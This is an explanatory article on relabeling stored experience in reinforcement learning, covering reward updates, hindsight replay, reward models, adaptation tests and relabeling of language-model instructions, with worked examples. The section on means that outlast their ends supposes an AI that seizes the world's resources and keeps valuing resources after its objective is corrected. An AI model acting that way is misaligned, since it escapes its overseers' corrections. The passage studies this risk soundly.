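# Relabeling Stored Experience with an Updated Reward Function

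## What does it mean to relabel stored experience?

Relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many agents keep a record of what they did, what happened next and what reward they got. If the objective then changes, the recorded events are still accurate but the rewards are out of date. Relabeling replaces the reward, goal or preference label attached to the stored experience and leaves the recorded behaviour unchanged. The agent can then learn the new objective from old experience instead of gathering more. This matters most where experience is hard to collect, as it is with physical robots or when people have to judge what a system has done.

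### Rewards, values and the replay buffer

An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The stored record of this step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) defines the return as the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a shorter route to the same reward gives a higher return.

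An agent halfway through a task cannot add up rewards it has not yet received, so it learns to estimate them. This estimate is the critic. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a there. A single transition is enough to update the critic. The learning algorithm computes a target,

y = r + γ V(s′)

and moves its estimate for the starting point towards y. The target is what the step paid plus the discounted worth of the place it led to. That second term comes from the critic itself, so each estimate leans on other estimates.

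Murphy works through a small example in which value spreads backwards from a rewarded move to moves that earn no reward. Three cells stand in a column with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and only the lower exit gives a reward, which is 1. The critic's estimates all start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. In the first episode, the agent eventually leaves the bottom cell through the lower exit, so that move gets a value of 1. In the second, it moves from the middle cell to the bottom one. This move earns no reward, but its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the move from the top cell to the middle one gets a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

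A replay buffer stores past transitions so that an agent can keep learning from them. The algorithm draws random batches from the buffer, which lets it use each step in many updates and breaks up the runs of near-identical neighbouring steps that make training unstable. Most of the stored transitions came from older versions of the policy. Off-policy methods can learn from them, but on-policy methods cannot, because they need data from the current policy. Q-learning, the standard off-policy example, uses the highest Q value available in s′ as its V(s′), whatever the agent did next. It can therefore learn from an old policy's steps, or even from the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset and does not act while it learns.

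Now suppose that after the second episode the designers move the prize from the lower exit to the upper one and relabel the buffer. The reward for the stored step through the lower exit changes from 1 to 0. The reward for the stored step from the middle cell to the bottom cell correctly stays at 0, but that step's target is still 0.9 because the critic still values the bottom cell at 1. Relabeling changes r but not V(s′), which comes from the critic rather than the buffer. The critic's values fall only when the algorithm replays the exit step with its new reward and then replays the step before it. *MAD-TD* (2024), a paper on learning values from replayed data, notes that the algorithm evaluates the next state with an action the current policy would take there, and that the buffer may hold no example of that action. If it holds none, relabeling has no record to correct.

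### Learning a reward from comparisons

So far the reward has been a known rule, but such rules are harder to write than they look. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match. An alternative is to ask people to compare pieces of behaviour, then fit a reward model to their choices. A reward model is a learned function that predicts how good a step or a response is.

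The usual link between the comparisons and the rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairs. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, apply it to short clips, or segments, of an agent's behaviour. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of segment A, and R(B) the same sum for segment B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

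Only the difference between the sums counts. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73.

In one example, segments A and B each have three steps. The reward model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for A, a total of 1.0, and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 for B, a total of 2.0. This gives a probability of 0.27 that a person prefers A. The person picks A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, here −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The slope of this loss has size 0.73 for each of the six rewards, and a small update raises the three in A and lowers the three in B. If the rewards could be adjusted independently and the learning rate were 0.1, each would move by 0.073. The totals would become 1.22 and 1.78, and the predicted probability of the person's choice would rise to 0.36. If the person had picked B, the more probable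 choice under the model, the loss would have been only 0.31 and the slope 0.27, so the rewards would have changed less.

The correction falls equally on all three steps of a segment, although the person may have liked only one of them. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, list this as a general difficulty of the approach, because the method has to work out which states and actions earned a judgement of the whole segment. That takes many comparisons in which the same states and actions appear in different segments. Also, when segments are of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction. Comparisons determine which of two segments is better and by how much, but they don't set the zero point. Two reward models can therefore make the same predictions for every comparison and still write different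 rewards into the buffer.

A real reward model is a neural network whose parameters are shared across all steps, so correcting its predictions for one segment also shifts the predicted rewards of steps that nobody has judged. This generalization is the reason for fitting a model, and it also means that a new batch of comparisons can change the score of every transition in the buffer.

### Three occasions for relabeling

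One reason to relabel stored experience is a change of goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Someone walking to the supermarket passes the dentist. The same walk is a successful example of getting to the dentist, a useful near miss for the gym if it crossed a road that leads there, and a failure for the office. The paper traces the idea of updating on every goal from every step to Kaelbling in 1993. The most common form today is Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method that relabels a failed attempt with a goal it did reach. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabeling to a robot policy that follows written instructions. When the robot fails at a task it cannot yet do, the method relabels the attempt with an instruction that it happened to carry out.

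Compute limits how much relabeling is practical. Relabeling every step with every goal multiplies the work by the number of goals. On a game benchmark with 512 goals, Matthews and colleagues found this to be 264 times slower than their own network, which outputs values for all the goals in one pass.

Stored experience can also be relabeled for a second task with its own reward. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulated two-legged walker with three tasks: run forward, run backward and jump. The tasks share the same body and physics and differ only in reward, so a stored stride from the running data can be added to the jumping data with a jumping reward. In *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), relabeling keeps an entry's state, action and next state but replaces its reward and task variable.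 Reaching a goal can be treated as one kind of task. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows this formally with a reward that is zero except for an infinite penalty if the last state is not the goal. Under that reward, the best task to assign to a recorded attempt is reaching the state where it ended.

The last occasion for relabeling is a revised reward model. The estimate of what people want has changed, though the task may be the same. PEBBLE, for instance, rescores the whole buffer each time its reward model is updated with new comparisons. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier system, by Christiano and others in 2017, needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. This kept the human effort low, but it meant that nearly all the rewards were the model's extrapolations. Abdelkareem and colleagues consider the computation needed to rescore a large buffer to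 be PEBBLE's main limitation.

The three occasions differ in how reliable the new label is. When a program checks whether the agent stood at the dentist's door, the new reward is correct. When a revised reward model supplies the label, the new reward is still a guess, though presumably a better one. The distinction is not perfectly clean. Yu and colleagues note that robotics projects often use a learned classifier as the reward function for a task, and a system that relabels failures with written instructions has to infer what the robot accomplished.

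### When a rescored transition is valid

Matthews and colleagues state the case for relabeling in a few lines, and those lines contain three conditions.

Relabeling works only if the new reward can be computed from what the agent stored. Murphy's survey gives an example from the video game Minecraft where this can fail. An agent might be given the goal "shear the sheep to obtain wool", but a single state or pair of successive states often does not show whether the agent has done this. The MineDojo project therefore trained a reward model on runs of recent video frames. A buffer that stores isolated transitions without their order cannot supply those runs, so the model cannot be used to relabel it.

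Relabeling requires the environment's dynamics to be the same under the new objective as they were when the agent collected the data. A transition records that action a in state s leads to s′, and changing the reward doesn't make that false. But suppose the two-legged walker now has to run with a heavy load on its back. A push of the leg that used to produce a stride now makes it stumble, so the recorded next state is wrong. Relabeling would assign the correct reward to a transition that can no longer happen. Murphy distinguishes goals from tasks for this reason, because in his usage tasks may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards.

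The learner must be able to use off-policy data. A policy told to go to the dentist would not have chosen the same steps as one told to go to the supermarket, so a relabeled walk is off-policy even if the agent took it a minute ago. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method, does not meet this condition. It improves the policy by averaging over the actions the policy itself takes, and a relabeled buffer contains those actions in the wrong proportions. Christiano and others accepted the restriction and used on-policy methods, which cope better with a changing reward but need far more interaction with the environment. Matthews and colleagues worked around it for PPO by training an off-policy network to learn about all the goals from the stream of data, and adding training terms that pull the PPO policy towards that network's choices.

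A rescored transition that meets all three conditions is accurate under the new objective, but learning from it can still diverge. Murphy describes a seven-state example, due to Baird, in which every reward is zero and the critic could represent the correct values exactly, yet its parameters grow without limit. The causes are off-policy data, a critic that generalises between states, and targets built from the critic's own estimates. All three causes are normally present when agents learn from relabeled buffers.

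### Means that outlast their ends

In the column of cells, the move from the middle to the bottom never earned a reward. Its value of 0.9 was instrumental value, which a state or action has only because it leads to something else that is rewarded. When the prize moves to the other exit, that value has no basis left, but it may not disappear immediately. By the end of Murphy's third episode, the agent has also stepped from the bottom cell back up to the middle, and that move has a value of 0.81 because the middle cell was worth 0.9. Suppose the exit's reward is then set to zero, and the agent replays the exit step, followed by the moves between the two cells in turn. The values of those moves go from 0.9 and 0.81 to about 0.73 and 0.66, then to 0.59 and 0.53. Each value is calculated from the other, so they fade over many updates even though every reward in the buffer is already right.

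In the toy column, this is only a delay. The general case matters to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because the usual remedy for a bad objective is to replace it with a better one and train the system further. Some means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for many goals. Murphy retells the well-known thought experiment of an AI told to make paper clips, which takes over the world's resources because nothing in its objective forbids it. If designers replaced that objective but the system continued to assign high value to resources, they would have corrected the goal and kept the dangerous part. The behaviour would also be harder to diagnose, since no current reward would explain it. Most retained value is welcome, however. A robot that can walk should not have to unlearn walking because its destination has changed, and people relabel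 experience to allow this kind of reuse. The worry is only about value that nothing in the new objective supports. Such value can survive in a critic that updates slowly, as in the column. A reward model fitted partly to old behaviour can also write it back into the buffer as reward, where further replay would reinforce it.

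## What goes wrong if old rewards stay in memory, and what does relabeling repair?

A stale reward can distort a choice made several steps earlier. Suppose an agent can either fetch a key, open a door with it and take a treasure worth 10, or walk to a lamp room and take a lamp worth 4. No other step earns a reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the critic has finished learning. Taking the treasure has a value of 10, opening the door 0.9 × 10 = 9, and fetching the key 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Walking to the lamp room has a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent fetches the key. If the treasure then becomes worthless but the critic keeps training on the stored reward of 10, the agent will still fetch the key, even though the lamp is now the better prize.

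### The key and the lamp

If the buffer still records a reward of 10 for the treasure, replaying it produces the targets 10, 9 and 8.1. The critic already has these values, so its estimates stay the same however long training continues.

New experience helps only slowly. Suppose the buffer holds 100 old records of taking the treasure, never deletes records, and samples them all equally often. The critic then settles on the average recorded reward. After one trip to the worthless treasure, that average is 9.90 and the estimated value of fetching the key is still 8.02. The agent has to make 126 such trips before the lamp has the higher estimated value.

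Suppose the designers relabel the buffer, changing all the 10s to 0. In each sweep, the algorithm replays every kind of stored step and updates all the values using the estimates from before the sweep.

| | Take treasure | Open door | Fetch key | Head for lamp room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relabeling | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
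| After sweep 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |

For two sweeps, the agent still prefers the key even though every reward in the buffer is right, because the correction moves back only one step per sweep. Replaying the steps backwards from the treasure would carry the correction all the way back in one pass. In practice, algorithms usually replay steps in random order and move each estimate only part of the way to its target. If every update covered a tenth of the distance, the agent would keep preferring the key until the 29th sweep.

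A missing step does more harm than a slow update, because corrected rewards can't propagate through a step that is no longer in the buffer. Suppose newer data have overwritten the step in which the agent opened the door. The treasure's value still falls to 0, but no stored step carries that change back to the point where the agent holds the key. Opening the door therefore keeps its value of 9, and fetching the key keeps its value of 8.1, no matter how many sweeps follow. A neural network might lower these values anyway by generalising from similar states, but it might also raise them.

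Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, propose a remedy for values that no new experience corrects. Alongside the ordinary updates, their algorithm picks states at random and pulls their values a small fraction η of the way towards a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η b

With b = 0, the value of opening the door would gradually disappear even without a stored record of opening it. The method improved on its base algorithms in all six changing environments that Störck and colleagues tried, including some where the rewards flipped. But it cannot distinguish an outdated value from a correct one for places the agent no longer visits. It also needs a way to generate plausible states, which is difficult when the states are images.

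### Revaluation in people

Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether people revise an early choice after learning something new about a later one. Students played a game with two steps. At the first step, option A paid 2 cents and option B paid 1 cent, and each led to a different screen. The students learned which option led where, then made paid choices at the first step only, and chose B about 12% of the time. Next they played only the second step, where the screen behind B paid 10 or 25 cents and the screen behind A paid 1 or 2 cents. Back at the first step, with no feedback on their earnings, they chose B 56% of the time, although they had never taken B and collected the larger prize in the same run.

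Gershman and colleagues attribute the switch to replay. On this account, people mentally rehearse taking B, recall where it leads, and raise its stored value. Students who had to count tones while learning about the second step later chose B only 41% of the time. In another experiment, everyone counted tones, and three minutes of rest raised the figure from 40% to 54%, although the students learned nothing new while resting. Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference, which suggests that the revaluation had already happened.

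The paper doesn't claim to settle the matter, since other accounts might reproduce the same results. A later study, *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), found such updating in how people rated the options but not in their choices. The design is also odd. The final choices paid only for the first step, so A was still better by a cent. Students who switched to B were acting on a value that depended on a second step they would no longer take.

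### The Local Change Adaptation test

Experiments of this kind inspired the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test for learning agents. Van Seijen and others introduced it in 2020, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. The test is aimed at model-based agents, which learn a world model that predicts the next state and the reward, and use its predictions to plan or to train a critic and policy.

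The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2. At first, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, and training episodes can start anywhere. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1 without the agent being told, and every later training episode starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave. Evaluation episodes still start all over the environment, and from most places the best plan is now to go to T2. To pass, an agent must come close to the best possible return both before and after the change, so it has to combine new experience near T1 with old knowledge of everywhere else.

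Wan and colleagues first compared simple agents that stored their values and world models in tables. One agent updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step and passed. Another had the same kind of world model but updated only the state it was in, and failed because values outside the zone never changed. During evaluation, it mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing. A basic agent with no world model did better because it kept walking to T1 for its reward of 1.

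An agent whose world model predicted two steps ahead also failed, even though it updated random states. Its predictions assumed that the agent would choose its second move as the old policy did. Relabeling would have the same problem if a buffer stored rewards summed over several steps, because the old policy chose the later moves.

The main subjects, PlaNet and DreamerV2, learn world models from images. They had to move a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets. Both systems mastered the original rewards but failed after the change, whether or not the researchers cleared the buffer. With the old data in the buffer, DreamerV2's world model predicted too high a reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the predictions elsewhere became badly wrong. Training only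 on data from around T1 overwrote what the network had learned about other places, a problem usually called catastrophic forgetting.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, call this the interference-forgetting dilemma. In their runs with a large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the reward had dropped from 4 to 1. That prediction matches the average of the old and new rewards, and is still higher than the reward of 2 available at T2. With a small buffer, the prediction for T1 was close to 1, but the world model had lost its estimate of the reward at T2.

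An intermediate buffer size doesn't solve the problem. In a small grid world, agents with the two largest buffers came close to the best return for a while after the change. By then they had collected many new records of T1 and still had old records of the rest of the grid. Performance fell as new data from around T1 replaced those old records.

### A buffer that forgets locally

When an ordinary buffer is full, it drops its oldest record, wherever that record came from. The buffer of Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead drops the oldest of the records near the new one. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1, and records near T2 stay.

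This requires a way to tell which states are neighbours. The agent first acts at random, and a network learns from that experience to map each state to a list of numbers. States one action apart get similar lists. The network then stays fixed. When a new transition arrives, the algorithm finds all stored transitions whose starting states lie within a set distance of the new one's starting state. If there are too many, it deletes the oldest of them.

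PlaNet and DreamerV2 need a further adjustment because they train on unbroken sequences of steps, and deleting a step would leave a gap. The algorithm therefore keeps the step and blanks out its reward. The world model still learns from the recorded movement, but its reward predictions no longer train on the old reward. This resembles relabeling, except that the old reward is removed without being replaced by a corrected one.

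PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q all passed the test with this buffer. DreamerV2's prediction for T1 settled near 1. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, deep Dyna-Q ended with about 30,000 stored transitions, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. These problems were small, though. Random behaviour was enough to explore them, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. The method also compares each new state with the whole buffer, which takes a lot of computation as the buffer grows.

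*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) sped up adaptation by dividing the world model as well. Its agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor and list of records. When a reward doesn't fit its group, the agent clears that group's list and retrains only that group's predictor. The agents also passed when the rewards were noisy and when the ground near T1 became slippery after the change. Standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents still failed. In *Adaptive World Models* (2024), an unmodified Dreamer agent showed a similar weakness when the target running speed changed, while agents that took the current task as an input adapted.

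A policy can fail to use accurate reward and value predictions. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) examines Dreamer-type agents that learn several tasks in turn and never clear their buffers. Their reward predictions and critics stayed accurate on the old tasks while their behaviour on those tasks got worse. The researchers then froze the world model and tried to recover a lost skill using only imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, while training the policy to imitate its own imagined attempts succeeded in all three. The rewards in these experiments had not changed, so this is indirect evidence about relabeling.

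### Discarding or rescoring

A local-forgetting buffer can remove a stale reward only after the agent returns to the place where the reward changed. In the key-and-lamp example, suppose the buffer holds at most 100 records of taking the treasure and replaces one on each new trip. The lamp would then rank above the treasure after 56 wasted trips instead of 126. Rescoring needs no trips. Someone changes the reward function and a program applies it to the stored steps. The records of the key and the door are still in memory, so training can propagate the correction back through those steps.

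Rescoring needs a reward function that can be queried about old steps. An agent taking the LoCA test doesn't have one. It discovers the change by receiving 1 where it used to receive 4, which doesn't show which other records are now wrong. When designers change a written rule, they can query the new rule directly. A learned reward model can also be queried, and in the PEBBLE paper's experiments, the method learned less well without rescoring. In either case, any errors in the new reward function carry over to the rescored records.

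Discarding old transitions also loses information that may still be useful. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) measured the effect of this loss when an environment's dynamics change. The study trained a simulated two-legged walker and compared replaying the whole buffer with replaying only the newest 10,000 transitions. When the walker's motors permanently dropped to half strength, using only recent data raised the average return from 177 to 323. When the motors alternated between full and half strength, using only recent data lowered the return from 481 to 290, because the discarded data would have become useful again. It also lowered the return, from 936 to 735, when the motors did not change.

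Whether discarding old experience helps also depends on the size of the change. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) drops all but its newest 10,000 transitions when its world model's prediction error jumps suddenly. In tests that triggered the discarding at the moment gravity doubled, the agent later averaged a return of 459, compared with 256 for one that kept everything. When gravity rose by only half, keeping everything worked better, with a return of about 900 compared with 716. These results come from one walking task, and the main comparisons used three runs each.

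Yang and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this pattern. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity from n_o old observations and n_f fresh ones, all with noise variance σ², and the old observations are off by M because the world has changed. The estimate has the smallest expected squared error when the old data get the weight

β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

With 100 old observations, 10 fresh ones and σ² = 1, the old data should get 91% of the weight if M is 0, 9% if M is 1 and about 1% if M is 3. The formula was made for changes in dynamics, which relabeling cannot repair. The same arithmetic applies to a changed reward, but correct relabeling sets M to zero, so the old records should get their full weight however large the change was. If the treasure later regained its worth, an agent that had kept and rescored its records could rescore them again, without having to gather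 new experience as it would if it had discarded them.

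## How does hindsight relabeling turn failures into training data?

Relabeling can also help an agent whose objective stays the same but is almost never achieved. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0 for each step that ends at the goal and −1 for every other step. Until it reaches the goal by chance, every reward is −1, so the rewards don't distinguish useful steps from wasted ones. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of n bits that an agent flips one at a time until they match a target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flipping will almost never produce the right one. A standard Q-learning network solved the problem only up to 13 bits, while the same network with hindsight relabeling solved it up to 50.

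### One failed attempt

In this method, the policy and the critic take the goal as an extra input, so the critic estimates Q(s, a, g) instead of Q(s, a). One network covers every goal, and what it learns about one goal can carry over to others. After each attempt at a goal g, the algorithm does the following:

1. It stores every transition with g and the reward earned under g.
2. It picks a state that the agent reached during the attempt and treats it as a new goal, g′.
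3. It computes the reward that each step would have earned under g′, and stores a second copy of the transition with g′ and that reward.
4. It trains an off-policy learner on random batches drawn from both kinds of copy.

Suppose a robot has to push a box from square 0 to square 7 along a row of numbered squares. A firm push moves the box one square, and a light push doesn't move it. The robot makes four pushes, and the box ends up on square 3.

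| Push | Box moves | Reward for goal 7 | Reward for goal 3 | Reward for goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Firm | 1 to 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Light | stays on 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Firm | 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The wasted push and the useful ones all have the same reward for goal 7, but not for goal 3. If γ = 0.9, only the recorded actions are considered, and the box can rest on its goal without further penalty, the last firm push has a value of 0, while the light push from the same square has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. The firm push from square 1 also has a value of −1, and the one from square 0 has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The critic can now learn to prefer firm pushes when the goal lies ahead. For goal 2, the ranking of the two pushes from square 2 reverses, because the box is already at its goal and the firm push moves it away.

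None of these records shows the robot how to get the box to square 7. But a robot that has learned to get the box to square 3 may get it to square 4 or 5 on a later attempt, and those squares then become goals for relabeling. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the relabeled goals get harder as the robot improves.

### Results on a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, on three simulated robot arm tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Across five runs, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With hindsight relabeling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Relabeling also helped when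 only one fixed goal mattered, although learning was faster when training included many goals.

DDPG failed on every task, with or without relabeling, when the researchers instead tried rewards that rise as the box gets closer to the target. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, because moving it the wrong way earned less reward than leaving it alone.

The lifting policy at first succeeded in only two of five trials on a physical robot. After the researchers retrained it with small random errors in the observations, it succeeded in all five.

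The lifting result depended on starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without that help, and the hindsight method always failed. This is expected because the method takes its new goals from what the agent has done, and an arm that never lifts a box produces no examples of a lifted box. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that they could later train without the box starting in the gripper if some of the targets lay on the table.

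The choice of g′ matters too. The researchers compared four rules:

- **Final:** use the state in which the attempt ended.
- **Future:** for each transition, use k random states that came later in the same attempt.
- **Episode:** use k random states from anywhere in the same attempt.
- **Random:** use k random states from the whole of training.

All the rules except "random" solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, but only "future" did so for sliding, plausibly because a step can only help cause what comes after it. "Future" worked best with k at 4 or 8. Higher values made performance worse because too few records in the buffer kept their original goals. Even at k = 8, only one record in nine does.

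### Why the new goal is legitimate

Rescoring is valid here because the goal does not affect how the box responds to a push, the reward is a known rule, and the learner is off-policy. The algorithm must also be able to identify a goal that a given state satisfies. For the robot arm, that goal is the object's position in that state.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reached state can replace the original goal because the two are the same kind of thing. Success means being close to whichever goal the algorithm supplies, so changing the goal does not change how the reward is defined. They contrast this with an instruction to weigh speed against energy use, since an agent does not "reach" a preference the way it reaches a place. Even with ordinary goals, where each new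 reward is exactly what the rule would have given, a collection of relabeled records can be misleading if luck decided some of the outcomes.

### From goals to tasks

Many tasks have no goal state. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* includes a simulated two-legged runner whose tasks each weight speed, energy use, height and rotation differently. No state in a failed run can replace such a weighting, so the method instead looks for a task on which the run did well, as measured by that task's reward.

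Choosing the task with the highest total reward does not work. Suppose the runner makes two attempts, and a program scores each of them as running and as jumping:

| | Reward as running | Reward as jumping |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 10 | 1 |
| Second attempt | 9 | 3 |

Both attempts score higher on running than on jumping, so both would be relabeled as running, and jumping would get no data. Yet the second attempt is better than the first as a jump, though worse as a run. The running scores are higher only because the rewards for that task are larger.

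*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* therefore ranks a new attempt against recent ones on each of a random sample of tasks, then relabels it with the task on which it ranks highest. Here the second attempt ranks first at jumping and second at running, so it becomes jumping data. Another rule, which needs less computation, takes the attempt's reward on each task and subtracts the critic's estimate of the reward the current policy would get. If those estimates were 9.5 for running and 2 for jumping, the second attempt would score −0.5 for running and +1 for jumping, so it would again become jumping data.

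The paper tested both rules in five simulated environments, with ten runs of each method. Agents trained with either rule learned faster and ended with higher returns than agents trained without relabeling or with random tasks as labels. The ranking rule needed as little as 20% of the experience. In two environments, the agent had to reach a target while saving energy and avoiding an obstacle that existed only in the reward. Hindsight Experience Replay could move the target to where the agent had ended up, but it could not choose a suitable obstacle. For one curved path, the ranking rule placed the obstacle inside the curve, which made the detour worthwhile.

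The researchers also tested whether each rule recovered the right task. They ran a fully trained policy on 1,000 known tasks and used each rule to choose from 100 candidates. The ranking rule's choices were fairly close to the true energy weights, with some noise. The critic-based rule was slightly more precise but failed when the energy weight was high, probably because the critic could not distinguish between those tasks. Choosing by total reward did poorly.

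### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* shows that choosing a task for a recorded attempt is the same problem, and derives a rule for making that choice.

Let τ be an attempt, ψ a task, and R_ψ(τ) the total reward that τ earns on ψ. The derivation assumes that an agent doing task ψ produces attempts with higher rewards exponentially more often:

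P(τ | ψ) = P_env(τ) exp(R_ψ(τ)) / Z(ψ)

P_env(τ) covers the environment's part in the attempt, such as how the ground responds to a step. Z(ψ) is the sum of P_env(τ) exp(R_ψ(τ)) over all possible attempts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a task given an attempt. P_env(τ) drops out because it is the same for every task, which leaves

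P(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

where p(ψ) is how common the task is to begin with.

Without Z, this rule would have the same fault as choosing by total reward. If running and jumping are equally common, the second attempt would count as running with a probability of 99.8%. Estimating each task's Z by averaging exp(R) over the two attempts gives a log Z of 9.62 for running and 2.43 for jumping. With these estimates, the second attempt becomes jumping data with a probability of 77%, and the first becomes running data with a probability of 86%. Adding a constant to all of a task's total rewards would not change these probabilities, because exp(R) and Z would be multiplied by the same factor.

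The log of the normalising term, log Z(ψ), equals the highest expected return any policy could get on the task, including a bonus for varied behaviour. The rule therefore compares an attempt with the best possible result on each task, whereas the critic-based rule of *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* compares it with what the current policy would do. The exact Z is rarely available, so the method estimates it from a batch of stored experience, as in the example.

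If the buffer holds separate transitions, inverse-RL relabeling chooses the task using the critic's value for each step instead of the total reward. It can therefore assign a goal that the agent did not go on to reach. In a small grid world, one stored path ran from A to B and crossed another that ran from C to D. Relabeling with the final state used the steps from A only for goal B. Inverse-RL relabeling also used them for goal D, which the agent could reach by switching paths at the crossing, and only the agent trained this way learned to reach every goal. Because the choice of task depends on the critic, a bad critic can assign a step to an unsuitable task, but the reward for that task still comes from the known reward function.

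The paper compared inverse-RL relabeling with other methods on six goal-reaching problems, including simulated arms and a four-legged walker. Inverse-RL relabeling always learned at least as fast as the alternatives, which included relabeling with the final state, a later state or a random goal. Using the final state did worse than using random goals on some problems. With much sparser rewards on two problems, only inverse-RL relabeling made progress. It also learned faster than random relabeling in three settings with other kinds of tasks, and ended with clearly higher rewards in two of them.

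In another set of experiments, the researchers used the new labels for imitation. They discarded the task labels from 900 demonstrations of nine desk-manipulation tasks, inferred new ones and trained a policy to copy the behaviour for each inferred task. This policy earned much more reward than one trained to copy all the demonstrations without labels, which did no better than chance. Similar experiments with a simulated cheetah tested the normalising term, Z, by adding a constant to one task's reward. The constant did not affect the full rule, but a version without Z assigned that task a disproportionate share of the data and produced a poor policy.

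### Language models and agents

To relabel a language model's answer, the method has to work out what the answer achieved and find or write an instruction that fits, because the answer has no position that a program can read off as the new goal. This is easy in arithmetic. Suppose the task is to make 38 from 3, 5 and 7, and the model correctly works out that 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. The method in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) changes the target in the prompt to 26 and adds the result to the training data as a success.

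Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, relabel instructions that contain several constraints. If a product description has to be in capitals and under 50 words, and the model writes 80 words in capitals, their method deletes the length limit from the instruction and gives the same text a reward of 1. The text also stays in the training batch with its original instruction and a reward of 0. The model writes six answers to each instruction, and the method replays two of the failures. Because the model wrote those answers in response to the original instruction, they are off-policy for the relabeled one, and the training objective reweights each word to allow for this.

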